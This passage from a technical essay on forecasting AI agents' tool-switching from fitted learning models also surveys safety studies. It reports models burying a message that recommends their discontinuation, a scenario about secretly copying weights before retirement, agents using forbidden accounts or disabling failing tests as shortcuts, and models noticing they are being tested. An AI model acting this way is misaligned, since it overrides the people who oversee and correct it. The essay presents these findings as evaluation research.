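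The instruction for writing the lesson also matters. When Nakayashiki used one instruction for both successes and failures, and let the model write that nothing needed to change, the share choosing the worse tool fell to 3.1%. An auditor who measures α− only within single runs would miss this effect, so a test of a harness that saves lessons must span at least two runs.

### Signs of a test

If the agent recognises the bandit game and follows a textbook rule of switching after every loss, the fitted α− will be high, and the auditor will expect the agent to drop a broken tool much sooner than it really would. The agent may also mistake a broken tool for a test, especially if the prompt mentions faults. *When Tools Fail* (2026) uses a prompt that warns that tools may occasionally fail and tells the agent to stop and report any step it can't complete. The warning could make the agent dismiss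 an early failure as bad luck, while the instruction could make it stop sooner. The auditor should copy the deployed prompt and include such a warning only if the deployed agent will have it.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes a broader objection to tests of this kind. Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Applying the answers to agents means assuming that they carry over to an agent built on the model, and that the agent's behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young especially doubt the first assumption, because an agent gets different inputs, has more actions available, and has to deal with their results. In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly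 copy itself. A deployed agent would have to infer this retirement from an email about a new version, in between messages about lunch and a fire safety policy.

This objection applies only partly to bandit choices. The agent chooses, sees the result and chooses again, so the auditor doesn't rely on the model's description of what it would do. If the game runs in the deployed harness, the gap between the bare model and the deployed agent also matters much less. But the game shares other weaknesses of a questionnaire, including short inputs, a fixed list of options and almost no irrelevant detail. In the game, the agent is told directly that machine X paid nothing, while the coding agent may have to find the failure in several pages of test output. The second assumption, that behaviour carries over between situations, is therefore as doubtful for α− as for a questionnaire.

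Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case against the first assumption preliminary and regard the matter as an open empirical question. They also criticise claims about a model's safety in general, which are much broader than a claim about α−. An auditor's forecast of seven failures is narrow enough for a few dozen runs to refute, and it seems a reasonable answer to the objection if those runs are actually done.

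### Evidence from exploring agents

Some experiments already show agents behaving as a learning model would predict. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose which of two other agents to give an arithmetic question, 50 times per run. One answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one of the two within a few rounds and stayed with it. In many runs, they settled on the less accurate one.

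A learner with a strong optimism bias would do the same. With the rates that Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude v1.3 in the casinos, the learner's value for the worse agent settles at about 0.90, far above the 0.5 it assigns to an untried agent. But this agreement doesn't test the forecast, because a habit of repeating choices would produce the same pattern, and Choi and colleagues compared the models with an exploration algorithm, not with predictions from fitted rates. Neither agent ever broke, so the experiment also can't show how long a model stays with an agent after that agent changes.

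The mistake is also less serious than it sounds. A player that tried each agent 25 times and then picked the one with the better record would choose the better agent only about three times in four. Staying with the worse agent for all 50 rounds gives about five fewer correct answers than staying with the better one. A broken tool fails every time, so a deployed agent has much more reason to stop using it.

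The value an agent gives the shell may depend on whether it explores before starting its task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents into text-based worlds, such as a simulated household, with up to 100 steps and no task, and counted how many items each agent discovered from a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions. Agents trained to complete tasks explored narrowly and often went back to what they already knew. A coding agent trained this way would probably never try the shell while the test tool worked. If a developer gave it time to explore first and it came to value the shell at 0.9, the forecast at α− = 0.1 would fall from seven failures to two. The study measured what agents discover, so its results can't confirm either number.

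Some evidence suggests that an agent's strategy is stable enough to forecast. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a seller who sets a minimum price in 60 auctions. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, the price sequences correlated above 0.99, and changing the sampling temperature made little difference. Instructions to seek or avoid risk, however, shifted the prices in the expected direction. These models are old and the study fits no learning rates, but the results suggest that a forecast is more likely to fail because somebody changes the prompt than because the agent is erratic.

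### A study that would settle the matter

A brief search found no study that fits learning parameters to language-model agents in a game and then predicts what the same agents do with real tools. Sohail and colleagues came closest, but they fitted the parameters and observed the behaviour in the same game.

A proper test of the forecasts needs many agents. With 11, the number of models in Nakayashiki's study, researchers could easily miss a correlation between forecast and outcome below about 0.76. With 30, they would detect a correlation of 0.5 about four times in five. Each of the 30 should run a different language model, because ten models in three harnesses each would give fewer than 30 independent results.

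The researchers would fit α+, α−, β and a habit term to each agent's choices in the casino game, with the same harness and reasoning effort as in the later test. They would then simulate each fitted model in the broken-tool task and publish its forecast before any agent played that task. Nakayashiki's procedure is a good template. He froze the plan, prompts and analysis code, deposited them in a public archive with a timestamp, and wrote the software so that it could not call any model until it had verified the deposit. He also reported where he departed from the plan. The main run cost $543.

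In the test itself, each agent would make 20 successful calls of its own before anything changed. There would be four conditions, with 50 runs in each:

- The tool breaks for good and gives a bare error.
- The tool breaks for good and the error explains why.
- The tool starts to fail at random on 30% of calls.
- Nothing breaks, which shows how often the agent changes tools anyway.

The outcome would be the median number of failures before the agent first uses the shell, with a limit of 20 for agents that never do. Stopping would count as a separate outcome. The error should depend on the ratio between forecast and result, because forecasting three failures when the answer is one is a worse mistake than forecasting 14 when it is 12. A suitable measure is

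error = | log₂(forecast median / observed median) |

A forecast of seven failures has an error of 0.49 if the agent leaves after five and 1.81 if it leaves after two. The researchers should also score the whole forecast distribution, because the median doesn't reflect the rare runs in which the agent gives up immediately.

The fitted forecast would have to beat several simpler ones:

- The median of the other agents in the same condition.
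- A forecast from the agent's own rate of switching after a loss in the casinos.
- A rule that switches after a fixed number of failures in a row, with the number taken from the casino choices.
- A trait score from the agent's earlier logs, if any exist.
- The result of five trial runs of the broken-tool task, with no learning model.

The fixed-number rule is a strong baseline. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people played a game where the better option paid 75% of the time and sometimes swapped places with the worse one. Among rules of this kind, switching after two unrewarded choices in a row earned the most. The five trial runs may be an even stronger baseline, and if they forecast better, an auditor who can build the real task has little reason to use slot machines.

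The share of correctly predicted choices would again be too crude to use as the main measure. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, a model that only repeats earlier choices predicted behaviour reasonably well, even in a game where the rewarded option changes once.

The plan should also state what counts as success. For example, the fitted forecast might need an average error at least 0.25 lower than that of the best simple forecast, with an interval for the difference across agents that excludes zero. At the prices assumed earlier, the casino games with reasoning would cost about $4,000 for 30 agents. The broken-tool runs would cost about $6,000, assuming 40 calls per run, with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call.

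The forecast is most likely to succeed in the condition with a bare error, because the agent has little information besides its past results. If it succeeds there but fails when the error explains the fault, auditors could use α− for tools with uninformative errors and test agents directly on the other tools. If it ranks the agents correctly but gets the numbers wrong, auditors could correct it using results from a few comparison agents in the new task. If it can't rank them correctly with a bare error, α− from a casino game shouldn't be used in deployment decisions.

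## Comparing the method with inspection of the model's internals

The forecasts so far use only the agent's choices. If a language model's weights are open, an auditor can also record the numbers inside it while it plays, look for a signal that behaves like a prediction error, and alter that signal to see whether the choices change. This takes more work than fitting a learning model, but it lets the auditor answer some questions that can't be answered from choices alone.

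### Two algorithms that make the same choices

An agent could estimate the value of its test tool in two ways. It could follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule, storing one value and correcting it after each result. Or it could reread the whole record before each choice and take the weighted average that the rule works out to, without storing a value or computing a prediction error. With a learning rate of α = 0.4, a starting value of 0.5 and the results 1 and 0, the updating agent gets 0.70 and then 0.42. The rereading agent gets 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.40 × 0, which is also 0.42.

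The updating agent and the rereading agent arrive at the same value after any series of results, so they choose alike in every game and no behavioural test can distinguish them. Rereading seems at least as plausible for a language model, which has access to the whole history at every step. The difference doesn't matter for a forecast, but it would matter to someone who wanted to alter the agent's internals, because suppressing prediction errors would stop the updating agent from learning and have no effect on the rereading one.

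Most rival algorithms behave differently on at least some tasks, so a better task can separate them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Llama 3 70B to predict the moves of a program learning to navigate a grid. The program used Q-learning, which extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule to decisions with several steps. A reviewer suggested that Llama might be using a simpler "look-up" rule, which repeats whatever move was made from the same square in the best-scoring attempt so far. On a 5 × 5 grid with a fixed start, look-up and Llama made very similar predictions. On a 7 × 7 grid with random starts, look-up's accuracy fell to about chance, while Llama still predicted well. Changing the task was enough to reject look-up, so an auditor should try that before inspecting the model's internals.

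### Looking for prediction errors inside Llama

For each token, every layer of a language model takes a long list of numbers, called activations, adds its own contribution to the numbers and passes the list on. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its list has 8,192 numbers. A single number usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so looking for one that equals the prediction error is unlikely to work.

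A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that describes the list in another way. It converts the activations into a larger set of features (16,384 in two of Demircan and colleagues' three tasks), most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the original list from the few that are active. Its training minimises

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (total feature activity)²

The first term keeps the rebuilt list close to the original, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes the network to use few features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing. They can set a feature to zero, rebuild the list and put the result back into the model. They call this a lesion, by analogy with brain damage.

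In the main task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which earned nothing, and then chose left or right again for points. It played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds. A player can judge the first choice only by what it leads to, so the prediction error needs an extra term:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the best next choice − expected value

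When γ is 0, the Q-learning error is the Rescorla–Wagner error. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better with γ = 0.99 than with γ = 0, and the difference was statistically clear. But the gain of 135 units of log-likelihood amounts to only 2% to 3% more probability per choice on average. Demircan and colleagues also tried a model that only repeats past choices, and it did worse than guessing. This was a weak test of habit, because a habit term with a fitted strength can't do worse than guessing, which is equivalent to a strength of zero. They suggest adding such a term in future work.

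They then trained an autoencoder for each layer on the activations recorded just before each choice, and correlated the autoencoders' features with the Q-learning model's prediction errors. The best-matching feature was in layer 34 and had a correlation of 0.58, so the prediction error accounted for about a third of its variation. This feature also jumped when the rewards changed partway through a run.

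The lesions are stronger evidence. Setting this feature to zero clearly lowered Llama's score and made its choices look less like Q-learning. Removing the feature in the same layer with the lowest correlation to prediction errors did not make the choices look less like Q-learning. This shows that the first feature contributes to learning in this game. However, the control was an easy one, because a feature unrelated to prediction errors may have little to do with the game. A feature that tracked the reward or the round number would have been a harder test.

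In the grid task, removing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made Llama much worse at predicting moves. In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama had to predict the next word in a walk around a hidden network of words. The best possible accuracy was 25%, and removing one feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Features resembling prediction errors soon reappeared in later layers, so removing one of them does not remove the signal. Two other open models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, had similar correlations, though both played the apple-and-orange game less well.

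Llama had learned only to predict text. Such computations are less surprising in the transformers that Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025) studied in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, because those were trained specifically on reinforcement-learning problems. The preprint *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* had also reported signs of relative values in the last layer of a model with no chat training.

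None of this gives the coding agent's auditor an estimate of α−. Demircan and colleagues set the learning rate at 0.1 for both good and bad news. They also averaged the prediction error over the last four steps because that fitted both the choices and the activations well, so part of the match comes from tuning. An autoencoder feature can't go below zero, so one that is at zero when nothing surprising happens can rise with good surprises but can't fall with bad ones. An auditor interested in failures would have to look for features that respond to bad news.

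### Steering an agent's exploration

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, to its activations h while it writes:

h ← h + s × v

Here s sets the strength. Researchers usually build v by averaging the activations for each of two kinds of text, such as refusals and compliant answers, and subtracting one average from the other.

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, applied this to exploration. Their agent, running Mixtral-8x7B, chose between two buttons at each step and usually settled on one within a few steps, even when both gave the same average reward. At each step they drew 25 answers and calculated the entropy of the choices, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly. They subtracted each run's average activations from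 the activations at each step, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to high-entropy steps.

Adding the resulting vector in a middle layer made the choices much more even. Raising the sampling temperature barely evened them out, even at settings where the answers became unusable. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect. A vector built from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and one built from the slot machines worked in the button game. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to apply a finding from one wording to another.

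Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its actions. That may be right, but the agent's choices were most evenly split at the start of each run, so the vector may partly represent being early in the run. The agent would then explore because it behaved as if it had seen few results. More even choices could also come from noise (a lower β) or from directed exploration. The steered agent wrote more about "variance" and "uncertainty", which suggests directed exploration, but Rahn and colleagues did not fit a learning model that could distinguish it from noise.

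In one example run, the wording of the agent's written reasoning gradually decided its choice at step 4, but by step 17 the agent picked the same button whatever reasoning it wrote. An auditor therefore can't assume that the reasoning before a tool call explains the call.

More recent work finds that such steering is possible but uneven. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studied how models search among related concepts, either staying within a cluster or switching to another. Steering changed how often they switched, but its strength depended on the model and the layer, and encouraging switches worked more consistently than discouraging them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that autoencoder features steer better than earlier results suggested if researchers use annotated datasets to label them, but still don't fully match ordinary prompting on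 AxBench, a steering benchmark. For a developer who only wants the coding agent to stop using a broken tool sooner, adding an instruction to the prompt is probably the better first step.

### When a feature does not carry over

A feature that tracks prediction errors in a slot-machine game may not respond to an error message, or it may respond without affecting when the agent abandons a tool.

Researchers can often read information from a model's activations at a position where the model doesn't use it. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a simple classifier identified with 100% accuracy, from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, which task the examples in the prompt described. Yet changing the activations at one position, in any of the 28 layers, never made the model switch to another task. Changing them at all the examples' answers at once, about 30% of the way through the layers,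 succeeded 96% of the time. A failed intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. In an agent's record of fifty tool calls, information about the tool's value may similarly be spread over many lines, so a change at one point would miss most of it.

A method for reading a model's activations can fail when only the model's settings change. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, a version of the button-game study, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear models to read gpt-oss-20b's choices from its activations. The linear models worked well at the reasoning effort they were trained on but failed almost completely at the other, although the weights and the game were the same.

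Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders are specific to each task. They removed features in layer 34 in the first task, from layer 40 onwards in the second and in layer 64 in the third, but having separate autoencoders makes it impossible to tell whether any of these are the same feature. The type of autoencoder may also be part of the problem. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary autoencoders often find noisy or very local concepts because they ignore how meaning develops over a text. They could therefore miss a quantity that changes slowly, such as a tool's value after fifty calls.

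The auditor would have to repeat the lesion with a real failing tool before using a feature from the casino game to forecast how the agent responds to tool failures. But an auditor who can stage a failing tool can also directly count how many times it fails before the agent stops using it.

### Access, labour and cost

The labour estimates in this table are rough.

| | Fitting a learning model | Autoencoders and lesions | Steering vectors |
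|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent's choices | Weights, and control of activations during a run | The same |
| Labour | Days | Weeks | Days to weeks |
| For a new language model | Play the game again and refit | Retrain and search again | Rebuild the vector and choose a layer again |
| Claim supported | How the agent will choose in similar conditions | One internal signal contributes to learning in this task | Pushing in one direction changes exploration |

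The difference in computing cost is modest. Demircan and colleagues trained the autoencoders for their first task on 18,000 recorded activations, close to the 20,000 choices in the behavioural design priced earlier. By rough arithmetic, training all 80 autoencoders on that many examples takes less than an hour on one data-centre GPU. Running a model of Llama's size takes several GPUs, but using four for a whole day would cost $288 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, about twice the price of a behavioural fit with reasoning.

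The bigger obstacle is access, because providers of closed models usually let outsiders see only text. An outside auditor therefore can't run these tests, although the provider could. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which studied when to intervene in an agent's run, was limited to open-weight agents of moderate size because its methods needed the probability of each token. It also had to rerun the agent from every step with each of four kinds of intervention. The system trained on these results improved the agents in all 12 settings, but it needs new data for each benchmark, agent and kind of intervention.

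### Combining a fitted model with an intervention

The two methods work well together because a fitted learning model predicts a number for every trial, which tells the auditor what to look for inside. For an open-weight coding agent, the procedure could be:

1. Fit a learning model with a habit term to the agent's choices, and calculate the prediction error on every trial.
2. Record the activations just after each result, and look for a feature that follows the errors after failures. Choose it using half of the runs and test it on the other half.
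3. Multiply the feature by 0.5 or 2 while the agent plays new games. Do the same with a control feature that is about equally active.
4. Fit the learning model again to the new choices, and see which parameters have changed.
5. Repeat the intervention with a tool that breaks, and compare the number of failures with the forecast.

In the second step, a string of failures helps distinguish the prediction error from the reward. The reward is 0 every time, but the error shrinks as the agent comes to expect failure. For a tool valued at 1, the errors are −1, −0.9 and −0.81 if α− is 0.1, and −1, −0.6 and −0.36 if it is 0.4. A feature proportional to the error would shrink by 10% or 40% with each failure, giving the auditor a second estimate of α− that doesn't depend on the agent's choices.

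The refit in the fourth step helps show why an agent switches sooner after a failure. Its α− may have risen, its β may have fallen, or its preference for the tool may have weakened. If the feature represents the error after a bad outcome, halving it should halve α− and leave the other parameters unchanged. At an α− of 0.1, the earlier forecast was that the shell would become the likelier choice at the seventh failure. Halving the feature should raise that number to 14, and doubling it should lower it to four. If β falls instead, the agent will try the shell earlier by chance, but the shell will still become the likelier choice only at the seventh failure.

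Steering by a fixed amount could be harder to interpret. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the point at which a model's behaviour changes depends jointly on the steering and the prompt's contents. Constant steering towards the shell might therefore have an effect like that of a few extra failures, which could appear as faster learning in a refit without a term for a fixed preference.

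Existing studies cover different parts of this procedure. Demircan and colleagues lesioned a feature and found that Q-learning predicted the new choices less well, but they didn't refit the model to see which parameter had changed. Rahn and colleagues intervened without a fitted learning model. Guiomar and colleagues started from a fitted model and examined gpt-oss-20b's activations during the game in which the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. At high reasoning effort, the activations moved away from the region typical of C at round 12 and settled near A from round 14, while at low effort they stayed near C, as the fitted models predicted. But the activations came from the last few tokens of the reasoning, which may simply name the button, and Guiomar and colleagues did not intervene.

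Inspecting a model's internals is probably most useful when an agent hardly reacts to failure, as with DeepSeek in the inspection game, because its choices then contain almost no information about why. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines how a model's observations affect its beliefs and how those beliefs affect its actions, and tests the second link by steering the beliefs. In one of its games, The Chameleon, steering worked no better than chance, probably because of how the researchers had built the steering vector. If a coding agent kept calling a broken tool and no internal feature responded to the failures, the auditor would suspect that the agent wasn't recognising them and try clearer error messages. If a feature did respond, an instruction about when to stop would be the better remedy to test.

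## Comparing the method with benchmarks, propensity tests and agent logs

An auditor without access to a model's weights can use methods other than bandit games. Benchmarks score how much an agent improves with experience, propensity tests check directly for a tendency, and logs record what the agent has already done at work. All of these cover more behaviour than a bandit game, but they may not show how many failures it takes before the coding agent stops using its test tool.

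### Benchmarks of learning

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 20 new text games with hidden rules. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who ran the Iowa gambling task.) Many of the rules are the opposite of what a player would expect. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. A model can't win such a game by remembering a textbook, which gives these games an advantage over bandit and card-sorting tasks.

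The agent plays most games five times in a row, and the five hardest games ten times. It begins each series with no memory of earlier ones, but within a series it keeps whatever its harness saves. Li and colleagues put the final scores on a common scale and fit a straight line to them:

score in episode t = starting level + slope × t

The slope is the average number of points gained per episode. Each agent plays three series of every game, and the five hardest games count as much as the other 15 together.

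Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, with a learning slope of 5.22. Qwen 3.8 Max had the steepest slope, 6.30, but a lower average score of 51.1. An agent that guesses the rules well at the start has less room to improve, so a low slope doesn't always mean slow learning.

A one-point difference in slope between two agents could be noise. Li and colleagues also ran agents that forgot each episode before the next one began. These agents can't learn from episode to episode, so their slopes should be close to zero, but the measured slopes were 0.42 for Kimi K3 and −1.08 for Claude Opus 5.

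In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rule stays the same. For comparison, the agents also played versions of these games in which nothing changed. The table shows the slopes over ten episodes for the seven models that played both versions in the same harness.

| Model | Slope, same details every time | Slope, changed details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
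| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 learned fastest when the details stayed the same and second slowest when they changed, while Qwen went from slowest to fastest. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.43. With seven models this could easily be chance, but it gives an auditor no reason to expect the faster learner in one version to be faster in the other. The agents' behavior in the transcripts may explain the change in ranking. Some agents kept choosing the menu position that had worked before, even after the menu changed. In one run, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again.

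The harness matters here too. GPT-5.6 Sol had an overall slope of 3.71 in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, and 5.66 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. In Codex, changing the details didn't slow it down at all.

A slope also combines exploration, memory and planning, so an auditor can't use it to count failures. Some of the study's other measures are closer to a disposition. In the games that stayed the same, the agents' action sequences in consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for people. After a worse episode, agents set a new personal best in the next one 22% of the time, and people did so 33% of the time. These results suggest that agents hold on to a strategy that partly works. But the human figures come from only the three best of the 21 to 30 players of each game, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

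The full benchmark takes 375 episodes per agent. Kimi K3 averaged 0.56 million tokens per episode and Sonnet 5 averaged 0.73 million. At $2 per million tokens, the price assumed earlier for input, a full run costs between $420 and $550, about three to four times the cost of 20,000 bandit choices with reasoning.

### A better score can hide a worse habit

Training can improve an agent's score and still make it more likely to give up on a good option. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small Qwen 2.5 models to play bandits with five options. The usual score in such games is regret, the total expected reward the player loses by not choosing the best option. Training lowered regret to about the level of standard algorithms. Chen and colleagues then counted the 300-choice runs in which the player never chose the best option after choice 150.

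| Player | Average reward | Chose the best option | Never chose it again after choice 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| The same model, rewarded for matching upper confidence bound | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Upper confidence bound itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Always picks the highest average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The trained model had the best average and, apart from the purely greedy rule, the most runs that went wrong for good. Its written reasoning helps to explain this. The model used a slightly different bonus for uncertainty from the one in upper confidence bound:

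standard bonus = C × √(log t / n)

learned bonus = C × √(log(n + 1) / n)

Here t is the number of choices so far, n is the number of times the player has tried this option, and C is a constant, 0.5 in this study. For an option tried once, the standard bonus is 0.76 after ten choices and 1.19 after 300, so the algorithm eventually tries the option again. The learned bonus stays at 0.42 however long the game lasts. If the best option does badly the first time, the trained model may never return to it. A coding agent with this habit might stop using its test tool during an outage and never find out that the tool was working again.

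The evidence for the habit is fairly good, but its frequency is uncertain. The 9.4% is six runs out of 64. If training had no effect, a split of six to none would occur only about 3% of the time. The three other training methods in the study also produced three or four such runs each. But the study tested small models from 2024, and their prompts listed only how often they had tried each option and its average reward. A tool that succeeded 50 times and then failed seven times in a row would still show an average of 0.88 in such a list, whereas an agent that reads the full record can see that the tool has just broken.

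Chen and colleagues found the habit by counting, without fitting a learning model. The habit would probably appear as a low φ in the scoring rule with φ and ρ. An auditor who has only benchmark scores can ask for the share of runs in which the agent never returned to the better option, which takes no extra work to compute.

### Scales with a good middle

Propensity tests measure the tendency itself. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each test question a band of propensity levels at which a system should succeed, because a propensity can be too strong or too weak. GPT-4.1 sets the band, using a written guide with a scale from −3 to +3. In the earlier example, where a 50% chance of $30 is the best bet, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to +1, so a system should succeed even at the reckless end of the scale, but not at the cautious end.

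If θ is the system's own level, its chance of success is

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The first σ falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the second when θ is too high. The factor A makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the band, and the steepness a is larger for narrower bands. With a basic steepness of 1, a system at θ = −1 always succeeds on the $30 question, one at θ = 1 succeeds 54% of the time, and one at θ = 3 only 4%. The researchers then find the θ that makes a model's observed successes and failures most likely, as an auditor does for α−.

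The propensity tests used about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities, so that failures would come from the propensity and not from a lack of ability. Without any special prompt, Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, close to the reckless end, and GPT-4o had −1.34. When system prompts specified levels from −3 to +3, the measured level usually followed, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most models. This shows that the scale responds to deliberate prompting, but it is weaker evidence that the unprompted value describes a lasting tendency.

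Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities improve predictions of success. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing scores 0.5. The test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the text provided, so a system that answers beyond its knowledge should fail on them. With neutral prompts, predictions based on the abilities each question demands had an average AUROC of 0.673. Adding one propensity, the tendency to answer without knowing, raised this to 0.689, and adding all four raised it to 0.693. On six benchmarks not designed around a propensity, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor had not trained on the benchmark, and close to zero when it had.

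These gains are small. The predictor received ratings of the questions but never the model's own θ, so the result shows only that it helps to know which questions call for caution. Whether knowing how cautious a model is would help an auditor forecast its behavior remains untested here.

The idea of a good middle band applies well to learning speed. Suppose the coding agent should stay with the tool after two failures in a row but leave it by the fifth, and it values the tool at 0.9 and the shell at 0.5. Staying after two failures requires 0.9 × (1 − α−)² to be above 0.5, so α− must be below 0.25. Leaving by the fifth requires 0.9 × (1 − α−)⁵ to be below 0.5, so α− must be above 0.11. The coding agent's α− of 0.1 is just too low, and the comparison agents' 0.3 is slightly too high. An auditor with a fitted learning model can calculate such a band without asking another language model to judge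 it.

The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion and temporal discounting, but it has no ready-made questions about learning from feedback. Its bands are also approximate. When GPT-5.1 rated the 8,374 usable questions without seeing the intended bands, it matched them exactly for 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Such errors largely average out over hundreds of questions unless most of them are in the same direction.

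Testing all 28 propensities costs only about $45 per model, if each question takes 200 tokens and the model uses 500 to reason. But a question about what to do after four failures is still a questionnaire item, so it has the weakness that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe.

### Changing the surroundings

Another kind of propensity test puts the agent in a situation and changes one feature at a time. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, did this with 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, the model ranks messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers count burying that message as unsanctioned behaviour.

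The researchers varied 12 features randomly and independently, and collected 628,653 samples. Six features, including a threat to replace the model, human review of its actions and whether the action would work, should matter to a model that is pursuing a goal. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the date and the amount of irrelevant text. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to about 50%.

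The two groups of features explained the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and what people wanted, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. When a goal or a conflict clearly affected a model in one of the workplaces, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not simply calculating consequences, although the prompts mentioned whether the action would work less prominently than they mentioned the conflicts.

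An auditor shouldn't read the rates themselves as forecasts. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the workplaces, so they changed the scenarios until it appeared. To keep the comparisons fair, they tried each change on randomly chosen models and feature settings. The newest Claude models in the study also often wrote that they might be in a test.

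The same method would work for the broken test tool. The auditor could vary the error message, the deadline, the instructions and the number of failures so far, and estimate how each changes the odds of switching. If each failure multiplied the odds by 1.5 and an instruction to act independently multiplied them by 2.25, the instruction would have the same effect as two failures, a comparison that a bandit game can't provide.

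However, a regression of this sort describes how behaviour changes without explaining how the agent decides. Järviniemi and colleagues identify this as the main gap in their work. They were unable to write an explicit model of the language models' goals and their beliefs about their situation, and they call for such models. A fitted learning model fills only a small part of the gap, because it represents the agent's expectations and how they change, but nothing about oversight or goals.

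### Tempting shortcuts

An agent whose test tool has broken may break a rule rather than just retry. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven terminal tasks, each with an official route and a quicker one that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent had to submit a training job before a deadline and could do so faster from an account it wasn't allowed to use. Each task had eight versions that varied the monitoring, the clarity of the rules, the stakes and whether the official route worked.

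The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases and took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases among the 210 runs of that version. Stressing that the task was critical had no comparable effect. By contrast, agents under pressure often chose simulated dangerous tools in an earlier test, PropensityBench, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note. The rates probably differ because the tests use different scenarios and kinds of pressure, so an auditor can't take either rate as typical.

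A permanently broken test tool is a blocked official route. If the shell is also off limits, the agent may use another team's account or disable the failing tests, and α− does not predict this. The auditor therefore needs a test of this kind as well as a forecast about switching. The test also needs enough runs. Each model played each version only 21 times, and a model that takes the shortcut 5% of the time would not take it at all in about a third of such sets. At the roughly $1 a run assumed earlier for the broken-tool task, all 168 runs for one agent would cost about $170.

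### Reading agent logs

In September 2026, Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 published agent runs from 21 benchmarks for *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. They analysed 27,803 of these after removing unusable runs and limiting how many came from any one combination of model, task and harness.

The language model gpt-oss-120b labelled what the agent was doing at each of 947,383 steps, for example planning, reasoning or executing. From the labels, Zhao and colleagues computed 211 features, such as how often an agent plans and how often planning follows an evaluation. Standard word-counting software added 107 features of the agents' language. A statistical model then removed the average effects of the task and the harness, and each feature had to pass three filters:

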